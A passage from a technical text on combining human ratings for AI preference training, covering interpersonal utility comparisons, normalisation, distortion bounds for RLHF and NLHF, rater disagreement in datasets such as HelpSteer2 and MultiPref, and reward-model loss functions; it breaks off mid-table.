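In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) defended adding up utilities, the economists' term for numbers that represent how much people value things. By the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, someone who must choose between A and B with an equal chance of turning out to be any of the six people should maximise expected utility. Here, that is the average of the six people's utilities. Choosing B means losing 1 unit five times in six and gaining 10 units one time in six, an average gain of about 0.83, so an impartial chooser picks B.

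Harsanyi also proved a theorem that needs no imaginary chooser. It assumes that each person's preferences obey the axioms, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Social welfare must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, an online essay, points out that it would allow some people to count for more than others, and that Harsanyi relied on the imaginary chooser's equal chance of being anyone to make the weights equal.

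Both arguments use utilities that come from choices between gambles. If somebody is indifferent between one answer and an even chance of a better or a worse one, the first answer's utility lies halfway between the other two. This measures the gaps between one person's utilities, but it can't show that the sixth person's 10 equals ten of anybody else's units, because doubled utilities would describe the same choices. Sen later added that the method mixes how much people gain with how willing they are to take risks.

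Harsanyi compared people using a general rule of reasoning that if two people are alike in everything we can observe, we have no grounds for supposing that one feels more than the other. If they differ in something such as health or upbringing, psychology could in principle explain how the difference affects their satisfaction. By that standard, the sixth person's allergy is a reason to believe in a strong preference, but nothing supports the caste member's claim.

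Robbins could reply that this rule is one more convention. But scientists use similar rules whenever they infer something they can't see, so his demand for a direct test looks too strict. In practice, though, developers rarely know enough about their raters to apply Harsanyi's standard. A rating dataset might include the fact that someone scored B ten points higher, but not that they have an allergy.

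### Sen: comparing people roughly

There is a middle position between those of Robbins and Harsanyi. Sen, in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), considers the claim that total welfare fell when Rome burned, even though Nero enjoyed the fire. To accept this claim, we need to know only that Nero's pleasure was less than the Romans' combined suffering, not exactly how it compares with each Roman's suffering.

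Sen's partial comparability gives each person a weight that converts their units into common ones, and lets each weight take any value within some range. One option is better overall if it has the higher weighted total under every allowed combination of weights. If the weights are unrestricted, this method ranks only the pairs on which nobody disagrees. It ranks every pair if the weights are exact, and only some of the disputed pairs if the ranges are in between.

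In the six-person example, suppose every weight lies between 1/k and k. The worst case for B gives the sixth person the lowest weight and the others the highest, so B is certain to be better only if

10/k − 5k > 0, or k < √2 ≈ 1.41.

The question can be settled only if one person's units are at most about twice the size of another's. A wider range leaves it open, because equal weights are always allowed and they favour B. Raw scores would usually fail this test. Benjamin and colleagues found that most people's stretchers lay between 0.4 and 1.6, so differences in scale use alone could make one person's recorded point stand for four times as much as another's.

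Partial comparability suits ratings of AI answers well because it lets developers specify how far they trust comparisons between people, instead of trusting them fully or not at all. However, it may leave a close pair of answers unranked, and a training algorithm needs a ranking.

### Giving everyone the same range, or the same variance

Normalisation always produces a comparison between people's scores, because it fixes each person's weight by rule. Variance normalisation, the main alternative to range normalisation, converts each person's values into z-scores. Here the z-scores serve to distribute influence among people, not to correct for how they use the scale, so they make sense even if the differences in spread are real.

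Dhillon and Mertens, in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), give the main argument for adding up range-normalised values. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Dhillon and Mertens weakened those conditions, applied them to preferences over gambles, and found that exactly one rule meets the weaker conditions, which is to rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then add them. The rule also has a practical appeal, because nobody can shift the total by more than 1, however strongly they feel or claim to feel.

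One of the conditions they weakened says that the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on a third. Dhillon and Mertens require this only when the third option is redundant, meaning that everyone considers it equivalent to the same gamble among the others. Other additions can change the result, as happens when the six people also value a third answer, C:

| Value of C to the five | Value of C to the sixth | Range normalisation | Variance normalisation |
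|---|---|---|---|
| No third answer | No third answer | A by 4 | A by 8 |
| −1 | 6 | Tie | B by 0.13 |
| −6 | 1 | B by 0.5 | B by 1.01 |

In the last row, the five people's values run from −6 to 4. Their preference for A is now only a tenth of their range, so together they add 0.5 to A's side, while the sixth person still adds 1 to B's. C can't win under either method, but including it changes the result from a clear win for A to a win for B.

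Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020), prefer variance normalisation. They wanted each party to a disagreement, whether a person or a moral theory, to have an equal say. Range normalisation uses only a person's best and worst options, so somebody who rates every option as either excellent or terrible has more influence over most choices than somebody who rates most options in the middle. Variance normalisation uses every option, and puts each person at the same distance from somebody who is indifferent between all of them.

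The middle row of the table shows the difference. C lies halfway between the sixth person's extremes, so this person's values vary less than their range alone would suggest. Variance normalisation therefore gives those values slightly more weight, which breaks the tie in favour of B.

But because variance normalisation takes every option into account, duplicates can change its result. If the developer adds an exact copy of A to that middle row, range normalisation still gives a tie, while variance normalisation now puts A ahead by 0.01. The margins are tiny, but the winner has changed without anyone changing their opinion. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so anyone using variance normalisation has to decide how to count them.

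Both methods work better over a large, fixed set of answers than over each pair separately. With only two options, each method gives a person who barely prefers A as much influence as one who strongly prefers B. If a developer normalises each person's values over hundreds of prompts, mild preferences stay mild compared with that person's strong ones. The last row of the table shows this effect, because the five people's dislike of C makes it clear how little they care about the choice between A and B. But the developer still has to choose the prompts, and if these leave out somebody's strongest concerns, normalising will magnify that person's minor ones.

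### Why give equal say to unequal preferences?

Majority rule looks wrong in the recipe example, because five people get a slightly nicer recipe but one gets ill. Anyone who trusts the numbers should choose B, but both normalisation methods select A if they are applied to only these two answers.

One reason to give raters equal say is that their scores are hard to interpret. The sixth person's 10 may reflect an allergy, a habit of using extreme scores, or an attempt to win. If developers added up reported strengths without a limit, a rater could outvote the others by reporting 100 instead of 10, and honest raters would lose influence to those who exaggerate. A fixed range or budget removes most of the temptation to exaggerate. Measuring strength by willingness to pay also discourages exaggeration when people actually have to pay, but it gives the rich more influence.

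Another argument for equal say applies even if the numbers are accurate. If disputes were settled by adding up how strongly people truly feel, somebody who feels everything ten times as strongly as others would win almost every dispute with them. Democracies don't give such people extra votes, and many would object if they did, because a vote reflects a person's standing as well as their satisfaction. On this view, the case for equal say doesn't depend on how well it approximates the true total.

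The argument for giving raters equal say is more persuasive for some ratings than for others. It has obvious appeal when people disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion. But if a rater reports that an answer would have injured them, the developer can investigate the claim, and if it is true, most people would want the injury to count for more than five mild preferences about style. A developer could handle such cases with a separate safety rule and give raters equal say in the rest.

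Multiplying values instead of adding them is another way to avoid the problem of units. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the product of the values, known as Nash welfare, is higher for the first answer because its benefits are spread evenly.

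The product doesn't require comparable units, since multiplying all of one person's values by 100 multiplies both products by 100. But it does require a meaningful zero for each person. In the six-person example, A's product is 4⁵ × 1 = 1,024 and B's is 3⁵ × 11 = 2,673, so B wins. If the sixth person's values were 101 and 111 instead of 1 and 11, the gap would still be 10, but A would win. Rating scales rarely supply a meaningful zero, because their lowest score is just the lowest one available.

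### Distortion: how much value comparisons can lose

Most preference training uses comparisons, which contain no common unit. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far this can lead a developer from the answers with the highest average utility. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio

(best achievable average utility) / (average utility that the training method achieves).

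A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds the best result, and a distortion of 2 means that it may achieve only half the average utility that was possible. The definition averages utilities across people, which requires one person's utility to be comparable with another's. Harsanyi assumed that such comparisons are possible, but Robbins would not have.

The proofs use a simplified model. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and different people can have different utilities. Each makes choices according to their own Bradley-Terry model,

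P(x over y) = σ(β × (u(x) − u(y))),

where a larger β means more consistent choices. (This β is different from the weight in DPO.) The developer sees an unlimited number of comparisons about a single prompt, possibly only one from each person. Gölz and colleagues illustrate their results with a person who picks their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, which makes β about 4.6.

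The six-person example fits this model if its utilities are divided by ten. A is then worth 0.1 to each of five people and nothing to the sixth, while B is worth 1 to the sixth and nothing to the other five. With β at 4.6, each of the five picks A about 61% of the time, and the sixth picks B 99% of the time. Overall, A wins 51.2% of comparisons, so training favours A, although B's average utility is twice as high.

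The error occurs because σ flattens as gaps grow. The sixth person's gap is ten times as large as anybody else's, but it moves their choices only about four times as far from an even split (49 percentage points instead of 11). If everyone had always picked the answer they preferred, A would have won 83% of comparisons, so the noise in people's choices reduces the error.

Whether choosing A is an error depends on the earlier question about units. If the developer range-normalised each person's values for this pair, A would have the higher average and there would be no distortion.

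Gölz and colleagues prove that, if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.34 when β is 4.6. Their proof imagines a small group that values one answer at 1 and the rest at 0, and a large group that values that answer at 0 and all the others at some tiny amount. The groups' sizes are balanced so that every answer wins exactly half its comparisons. The small group's favourite has a much higher average utility, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from the other answers.

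Asking each person for two or more comparisons could help in principle, because the pattern of their choices might reveal which group they belong to. Gölz and colleagues show that the usual methods don't benefit from the extra comparisons and are still subject to the same lower bound. Halpern and colleagues describe other research in which two comparisons per person are enough to identify all the types of rater in a population, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured.

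### Standard training and its rival

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) reaches this lower bound exactly, so in the worst case no method does better. It looks for a model that wins at least half its comparisons against any other model that has moved no further from the same starting point. It does this without a reward model that gives each answer a single number.

RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees:

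| Method | No limit on moving away from the starting model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β when β is large, at most about β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |

When β is 4.6, the full formula for the upper limit, which β²/4 approximates, gives about 5.5. The exponential growth is more worrying, because developers nearly always limit how far a model can move from its starting point. If the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit.

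Gölz and colleagues explain the exponential result with three answers, here called X, Y and Z. A large majority values Z at 1, X at 1/β and Y at 0, while a tiny minority values only Y. Z appears often in the comparison data, but the starting model almost never produces it, and the limit on how far training can move the model keeps it rare. In practice, the choice is between X and Y.

Suppose β is 4.6 and the minority makes up 3.5% of people. People prefer X to Y about 71% of the time in direct comparisons, and X's average utility is six times as high. But nearly all the comparisons in the data are with Z, which Y beats 4.4% of the time and X only 4.3%. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by how often they beat the answers that usually appear in the data. It therefore gives Y the higher reward, and RLHF trains the language model to produce Y. NLHF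 compares only models that training can produce, and selects X.

The result also applies to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank chatbots by fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to many people's choices. The top-ranked chatbot could be less useful to the average user than one ranked below it. These are worst cases, however, and don't show that any existing leaderboard or model has this problem.

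### The 2026 reply

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), argue that RLHF is better than these results suggest. They analyze RLHF with clipped rewards, where the developer limits how extreme rewards can be, and trace the exponential growth to the mismatch between the answers in the preference data and those the starting model produces. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

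If answers are as frequent in the data as in the starting model's output, the distortion of RLHF grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible result apart from a constant factor. If the frequencies differ, then in a representative case the distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B. Here B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the data and its frequency in the model's output. A ratio of 1,000 gives a B of about 6.9, and a ratio of a million gives only 13.8. According to the plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the loss is therefore fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

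The reply is consistent with the 2025 proofs, which depended on this kind of mismatch and left the matched case open. But it changes the practical advice. Instead of abandoning RLHF, developers can collect comparisons between answers from the model they are about to train. Ouyang and colleagues did roughly this when their contractors ranked the model's own answers. UltraFeedback's answers come from 17 models, so a developer who uses them to train another model risks a larger mismatch.

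Even in the best case, comparisons leave a distortion of about β/2. The 2025 analysis also deals with one prompt at a time, so it doesn't cover the losses Whitfill and Slocum described, in which a model improves on unimportant prompts at the expense of important ones.

### PRISM: treating ratings as welfare

Kirk and colleagues used real ratings from PRISM to study how much people's welfare depends on who chooses the model that everyone must use. They measured the welfare a model provides in two ways: its average rating from 1 to 100, and how often people rated it highest among the models that answered their opening message.

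The two measures differ in how they compare people's scores. The average rating, like the second row of the six-person table, counts a point from one person as equal to a point from another and stops at 100. The other measure is more like a vote, because a favourite counts the same whether it won by 1 point or 60. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scores on their slider are less comparable between people than rankings are.

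In each simulated decision, a random group picked the model with the highest average rating among its members. The groups contained 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from samples designed to represent the United States or the United Kingdom, or 100 people who were all men, all white or all at least 45 years old. The researchers then calculated how well the chosen model served the whole population and the people excluded from the restricted groups.

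Smaller groups were more likely to choose a worse model, and leaving people out tended to lower their welfare. An overall average can hide this loss. In the United States, groups of 100 white participants seemed to choose models that were better on average for the whole population than those chosen by representative groups of 100, but these models were worse for participants who weren't white.

Differences in how people use the scale could affect the rating-based results. Some people rate more harshly than others, but this should largely even out because the average participant rated 14 of the 21 models, chosen at random. Differences in spread don't even out in the same way. A person who uses the whole slider has more influence on the average than one who keeps every score between 60 and 75, which is unjustified unless they really do care more. Repeating the analysis with range-normalised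 ratings would show whether this changes the results.

The measure based on favourites avoids this problem, and it shows how divided people were. In the American sample, even the model that scored highest on this measure was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared with up to three others.

Kirk and colleagues also warn that satisfying people's preferences may not make them better off. For example, some participants may want a chatbot that seems human, despite evidence that such chatbots can cause harm. Robbins had argued more generally that proving an increase in satisfaction would not establish what anyone ought to do.

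## Keeping disagreement visible when ratings are combined

An answer that four raters score 5, 5, 1 and 1 has the same mean as an answer they all score 3, even though two raters loved the first answer and two thought it failed, while all four found the second mediocre. A reward model trained on the means would learn to predict 3 for both. Training on the individual scores with squared error doesn't help, because the prediction that minimizes the total error for the first answer is also 3.

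### What the spread can show

Reporting the standard deviation as well would separate these two answers, since it is 2 for the first and 0 for the second. But on a bounded scale, the largest possible spread depends on the mean. Any score s between the lowest score m and the highest score M satisfies (M − s)(s − m) ≥ 0. Averaging this over all raters and rearranging gives

variance ≤ (mean − m) × (M − mean).

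The spread reaches this limit when every score is at one end of the scale or the other. It is smallest when all scores are at the whole numbers nearest the mean. Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025), in *Under my umbrella*, derive both limits and name their paper after the shape they make on a graph. On a scale from 1 to 5, the limits are:

| Mean | Smallest standard deviation | Largest standard deviation | Share of 1s at the largest |
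|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 4.0 | 0 | 1.73 | 25% |
| 4.5 | 0.50 | 1.32 | 12.5% |
| 4.8 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 5% |

On a 1-to-5 scale, a standard deviation of 0.87 is unremarkable when the mean is 3, but it is the largest possible when the mean is 4.8. It occurs there when 19 raters in 20 give a 5 and the other gives a 1. Low spread near the top of the scale is therefore weak evidence of agreement, because a high mean forces the spread to be low and the ceiling may hide further differences among the 5s.

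Fünderich and colleagues cite Taylor and colleagues, who concluded that standard deviations from rating scales are unsuitable for comparing agreement between samples with different means. Economists have the same difficulty when they compare inequality in bounded variables (Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky, 2022, *Inequality measurement for bounded variables*). Low spread is more informative in the middle of a scale, where the scale's limits don't force it. In *CzeLex*, a set of ratings for 9,601 Czech words, pleasantness ratings vary little at the ends of the scale, as they must, but also around the neutral midpoint.

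One remedy is to compare the spread of the ratings with the largest spread possible at their mean. *Sidelining the mean* (Mestdagh, 2017) describes an index based on this idea. However, the comparison can exaggerate disagreement near the top of the scale. On a 1-to-5 scale, scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4 have 46% of the largest standard deviation possible at their mean, while scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4 have 35%. A count of how many raters gave each score is harder to misread.

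### How cleaning removes disagreement

HelpSteer2-Preference shows what can happen when developers treat disagreement as noise. Three to five raters compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no 0, to discourage raters from sitting on the fence. Wang and colleagues then cleaned the labels in three steps:

1. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair, to limit the influence of outliers, and rounded their mean to the nearest whole number.
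2. They dropped pairs whose three labels spanned more than 2 points, because they couldn't confidently estimate the true preference. This removed 10% of tasks.
3. They dropped pairs with a rounded mean of 0, because such uncertain preferences might add noise to training. This removed another 22%.

Agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.843 after the second step and 0.878 after the third. About 70% of the pairs (7,118) remained.

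Much of this rise comes from the procedure itself, since discarding the labels that differ most would raise agreement even among people who chose at random. The rules also guarantee that the labels kept for each remaining pair all favour the same answer. The scale has no 0, so labels that favour different answers are at least 2 points apart, and only −1 and 1 can pass the second step together. Three labels that mix −1 and 1 average −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to 0, so the third step removes them. The final kappa can therefore reflect only disagreement about how much better an answer is.

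The first step can even create a clear preference where the raters had none on average. Suppose five raters give −3, −3, 1, 2 and 3. Their mean is 0, but the three closest labels are 1, 2 and 3, with a mean of 2. The dataset then lists the second answer as better and leaves out the ratings of the two people who thought the first was much better.

Filtering makes sense if the aim is to teach a reward model differences that nobody disputes. But it removes both near-ties and strong disagreements. Labels of −1, −1 and 1 probably mean that the answers are about equally good, while labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 mean that people want different things. A developer can't use the filtered data to find out which prompts divide people.

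### Why people prefer different answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained and released the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. They called a pair diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's diverged. In 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, some raters on each side considered their preferred answer significantly better.

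The two datasets aren't directly comparable. MultiPref's raters compared the answers, but HelpSteer2's scored them separately, so the researchers had to infer preferences from differences in scores. This hides any disagreement between raters who gave both answers a 5. Mistakes also produce split votes. If four raters agreed about which answer was better but each independently picked the wrong one 10% of the time, 34% of pairs would have a dissenting vote.

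To find out why people disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of causes. Three of them then labelled 50 more pairs from each, with moderate agreement. A pair can have several causes:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
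| Taste, for instance in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not from raters' mistakes. The examples make this plausible. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace is a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and reasonable people could prefer either answer. But the text of the answers can't show whether a rater voted carelessly, and a reader can nearly always find some difference between two answers that might explain a disagreement. A stronger test would check whether answers differ as much in length or format when raters agree.

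### Do reward models notice?

Ideally, a reward model would give similar rewards to two answers that divide people. Zhang and colleagues trained regression models on HelpSteer2's combined scores and measured the gap between the rewards for the two answers in each test pair. The average gap was 1.57 when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. It was 1.22 for diverging pairs and rose to 1.34 for the most sharply divided ones.

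Language models used as judges did no better on MultiPref. They picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs on which raters diverged and 73.1% of pairs on which raters agreed. Picking a winner when raters disagree can penalise a model for a reasonable policy. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts in the WildBench benchmark that they predicted would be most divisive. In six cases, the prompt was unclear and one model asked what the user meant. The judge marked that model down in five of them.

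### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional reward models predict a range of possible judgements for each answer instead of a single reward. One version, from Zhang and colleagues, predicts the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve for each answer, so the difference between two answers' rewards also follows a bell curve. Differences between −0.5 and 0.5 count as ties, differences of up to 1.5 in either direction as slight preferences, and larger differences as significant preferences. Training brings the predicted share of each judgement close to its share among the raters.

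Two pairs with equal mean rewards can then lead to very different predictions. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the answers.

A second version predicts the chance of each score from 1 to 5 and measures divisiveness by multiplying the chance of a 1 by the chance of a 5. If the predicted chances match the shares in the example at the start of this section, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the divided answer and 0 for the mediocre one.

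To test the models, the researchers used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a method ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The results on HelpSteer2 were:

| Reward model | Picks the preferred answer | AUROC for divided pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 68.3% | 0.482 |
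| Regression, combined labels | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Bell curve for each answer | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Chance of each score | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Training the single-reward models on every rater's label didn't raise their AUROC above 0.5. On MultiPref, the bell-curve model reached 0.615, compared with 0.458 for Bradley-Terry. Predicting a spread lowered accuracy little, if at all, but it identified divisive pairs only somewhat better than chance.

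Comparisons alone aren't enough to estimate such a spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no separate spread, so it represents an even split as a reward gap of zero, the same as a tie.

Fang and colleagues solve the first problem by adding two coarse labels for each answer, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 2 and 4. If 84% of judgements put an answer above the low bar and 16% put it above the high one, the fitted bell curve has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 3 but the standard deviation is 2. The method works like ordered probit with two known cut points,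 so it also relies on the bell curve to estimate how judgements are spread above the high bar.

When trained on MultiPref, the best version raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from Bradley-Terry's 71.7% to 82.1%, but lowered it on a second benchmark from 59.3% to 56.3%. The coarse labels came from a separate reward model or from language models acting as judges, so some of the gain may come from what those models had already learned about good answers.

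A bell curve also can't represent two opposing camps. If the real scores are 5, 5, 1 and 1, a bell curve with the same mean (3) and standard deviation (2), divided at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, predicts that 55% of raters will give a 2, 3 or 4, though none did. Such splits are common, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). In HelpSteer2's individual labels, helpfulness scores differed by at least two points for 43% of answers, and 24% of answers received both low and high scores.

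Their own model doesn't assume a shape for the distribution. It generates 32 possible scores for each answer, refining each one from random noise. These scores formed separate groups for 63% of answers that had both low and high human scores, but also for 38% of answers whose human scores differed by at most one point. Separate groups are therefore an unreliable sign that raters were split on any single answer.

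Another approach, described in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), uses a set of reward models in which the share favouring each answer matches the share of raters who prefer it. If 70% of raters prefer an answer, 70% of the reward models should too. Each model represents one consistent point of view, which a wide bell curve does not, and a developer can use each one to train a separate language model.

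Keeping every rating may also change what a model learns. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers on five-point scales. Training on all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes did. However, each answer had 3.1 raters on average, so keeping every rating also provided about three times as many training examples. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of preserving disagreement from the benefit of more data.

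### Twenty-five ratings for each answer

Three or four ratings per answer are too few to show how people disagree about it. If 10% of people would give an answer a 1, a random sample of four raters would include none of them 66% of the time, compared with 7% for a sample of 25.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 judgements per item for 50 open-ended prompts, which have no single right answer. People scored 15 answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs, for a total of 18,750 scores and 12,500 comparisons. The researchers measured disagreement about an answer by entropy, which is

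−Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of raters giving each score. Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same score and 1 when raters split evenly between two scores. It doesn't take account of distance, so half 4s and half 5s count as much as half 1s and half 5s.

Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human scores with scores from 56 language models, six leading reward models and four model judges. The correlations were clearly lower for the answers with the highest entropy and for answers of similar quality. They conclude that these systems are poorly calibrated where tastes differ.

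Part of this drop may come from how the researchers chose the answers. Entropy is highest when scores are spread evenly over the whole scale, which gives a mean of 3, so the most disputed answers tend to have similar averages. Correlations, like the ICC, usually fall when averages are close together. The researchers got the same result with other ways of choosing the answers, but those may also narrow the range of averages.

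Their measure for comparisons can't distinguish complete agreement that two answers are equal from an even split. It subtracts from 1 the share of raters who chose the more popular answer, counting each tie as half a vote. If all 25 raters call a tie, disagreement is 1 − 12.5/25 = 0.5. It is also 0.5 if 10 raters prefer each answer and 5 call a tie.

In the same work, Jiang and colleagues found that language models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared time to a river or a weaver. They worry that reward models overvalue one of several answers that people like equally, which would push language models towards that answer. They didn't test whether this causes the repetition.

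### Publishing conflicting ratings

OpenAI has tried asking people what they want from an answer and publishing the conflicts between their views. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers, then rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria.

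After cleaning, the full dataset has 986 prompts with about 15 criteria each, some of which conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another is that it should give relevant Islamic context. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are compatible with one another. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

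The short version predicts preferences about as well as the full one. In a follow-up study with 982 people, participants preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons with either version. The full version ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking, and the short version 76%. But this test mostly measures agreement with typical raters, so it can't show what minorities lose when a developer drops their criteria.

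Even the full version's score hides some disagreement. It weights each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If half the raters give a criterion 10 and the other half give it −10, the average is 0, so the criterion has no effect, just like one nobody cares about. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that any single score imposes a particular compromise when preferences are split. They recommend reporting results under different weightings or for different groups, which is possible because they released the individual criteria and ratings.

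### What to store and what to report

Developers can't recover individual ratings from an average, so a useful record would include each score, an anonymous code for the rater, the order in which items appeared and any written reason. It would also distinguish a tie from a skipped question, and developers cleaning the data would mark labels as excluded rather than delete them. This matters when a minority disagrees strongly, because a dissenting score of 1 might come from someone the answer could harm.

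No single summary is enough for reporting. The measures described above disagree even about very simple sets of scores:

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Entropy | Share of 1s × share of 5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 2, 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4 | 1.73 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Developers can calculate all four measures from the number of raters who chose each score, which is only five numbers on a five-point scale. Those who can't afford 25 ratings for every answer could collect them for a random sample. Collecting 25 ratings for 5% of answers and four for the rest would take about 26% more ratings than collecting four for every answer.

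### Telling disagreement from error

A count of scores shows that raters differ but not why. Older statistical methods assume that each item has one correct label and estimate how reliable each rater is at finding it. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes training model judges to predict the full range of human judgements, on the view that disagreement can be legitimate. The older methods are better for questions with one right answer, such as whether a date is correct, while predicting the range is better for questions such as tone, where raters can disagree and all be right.

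*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling errors into those caused by the item, such as an ambiguous sentence that misleads everyone, those caused by lasting differences between raters, such as medical knowledge, and those caused by passing lapses, such as tiredness. The paper also extends this model to tasks where the true label may differ from person to person, and offers a test of whether one shared truth or individual truths fit a dataset better.

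Repeated ratings measure noise and help to separate lasting differences from lapses. If the people who gave 5, 5, 1 and 1 give the same scores a month later, the disagreement is stable. If they give 1, 5, 5 and 1, in the same order, two of them have reversed their scores, and the split may mean little. But stability doesn't prove that a preference is valid, because someone may misunderstand the instructions the same way both times.

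Asking for reasons can reveal such misunderstandings. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled how pairs of sentences relate to each other and explained their choices. In a second round, each annotator judged whether the explanations made sense for their labels. They reviewed all 1,933 labels and explanations, including their own, without names attached, and didn't have to agree on a single answer. If annotators reject their own explanation, the label was probably a mistake. If they stand by it and others accept it too, the disagreement is more likely to be real.

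The raters for HelpSteer2-Preference justified their choices in writing. A developer with a similar dataset could collect written justifications in a second round, only for the pairs the raters disagreed on, before deciding which of those pairs to drop.

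## Training a reward model on ratings and preference strength

A developer who has kept all the ratings and preference-strength labels, such as "much better", still has to choose a loss function, the formula that measures how wrong a reward model's predictions are during training. Some loss functions ignore preference strength. Others use it to set how far apart two rewards should be or how much a comparison should count. Loss functions also differ in how they treat two answers that both have the top score, which can reduce or worsen a ceiling effect.

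### The main losses

Let d be the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the other, and let m be the rater's stated preference strength, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better).

| Approach | Loss | Role of strength |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | −log σ(d) | None |
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | The gap should exceed m |
| Scaled | −m × log σ(d) | The pair counts m times |
| Soft label | −p × log σ(d) − (1 − p) × log σ(−d) | p is higher for stronger preferences |
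| Ordered categories | −log[σ(b − d) − σ(a − d)] | The gap should lie between cut points a and b |
| Regression | (r − s)² for each answer | Enters only through the scores s |

The winner-only loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Lambert says that the most common practice is to reduce graded judgements to a winner, and that none of the many modifications has become the standard.

Developers choose the sizes of margins and the values of soft labels by hand. One set of soft labels sets p to 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four levels of preference strength. Afsharrad and colleagues object that nothing in the data justifies such choices. In their version of ordered categories, the model learns the cut points along with the rewards.

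The top category has no upper cut point, so its ordinal loss simplifies to −log σ(d − a), where d is the reward gap and a is the category's lower cut point. This differs from the margin loss only in that the margin a is learned instead of fixed in advance. The two losses differ more for weak preferences. If "slightly better" covers gaps between 1 and 2, the ordinal loss shrinks a gap of 4, while the margin loss keeps widening it.

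### How hard each loss pulls

The gradient of a loss determines how strongly one comparison changes the rewards. In the next table, a positive number means the update widens the gap between the two answers' rewards, and a negative number means it narrows the gap. The rater called the preferred answer much better, so m is 3. The soft label is 0.95, and the top cut point is at 3.

| Loss | Formula for the pull | Pull at equal rewards | Pull at a gap of 4 |
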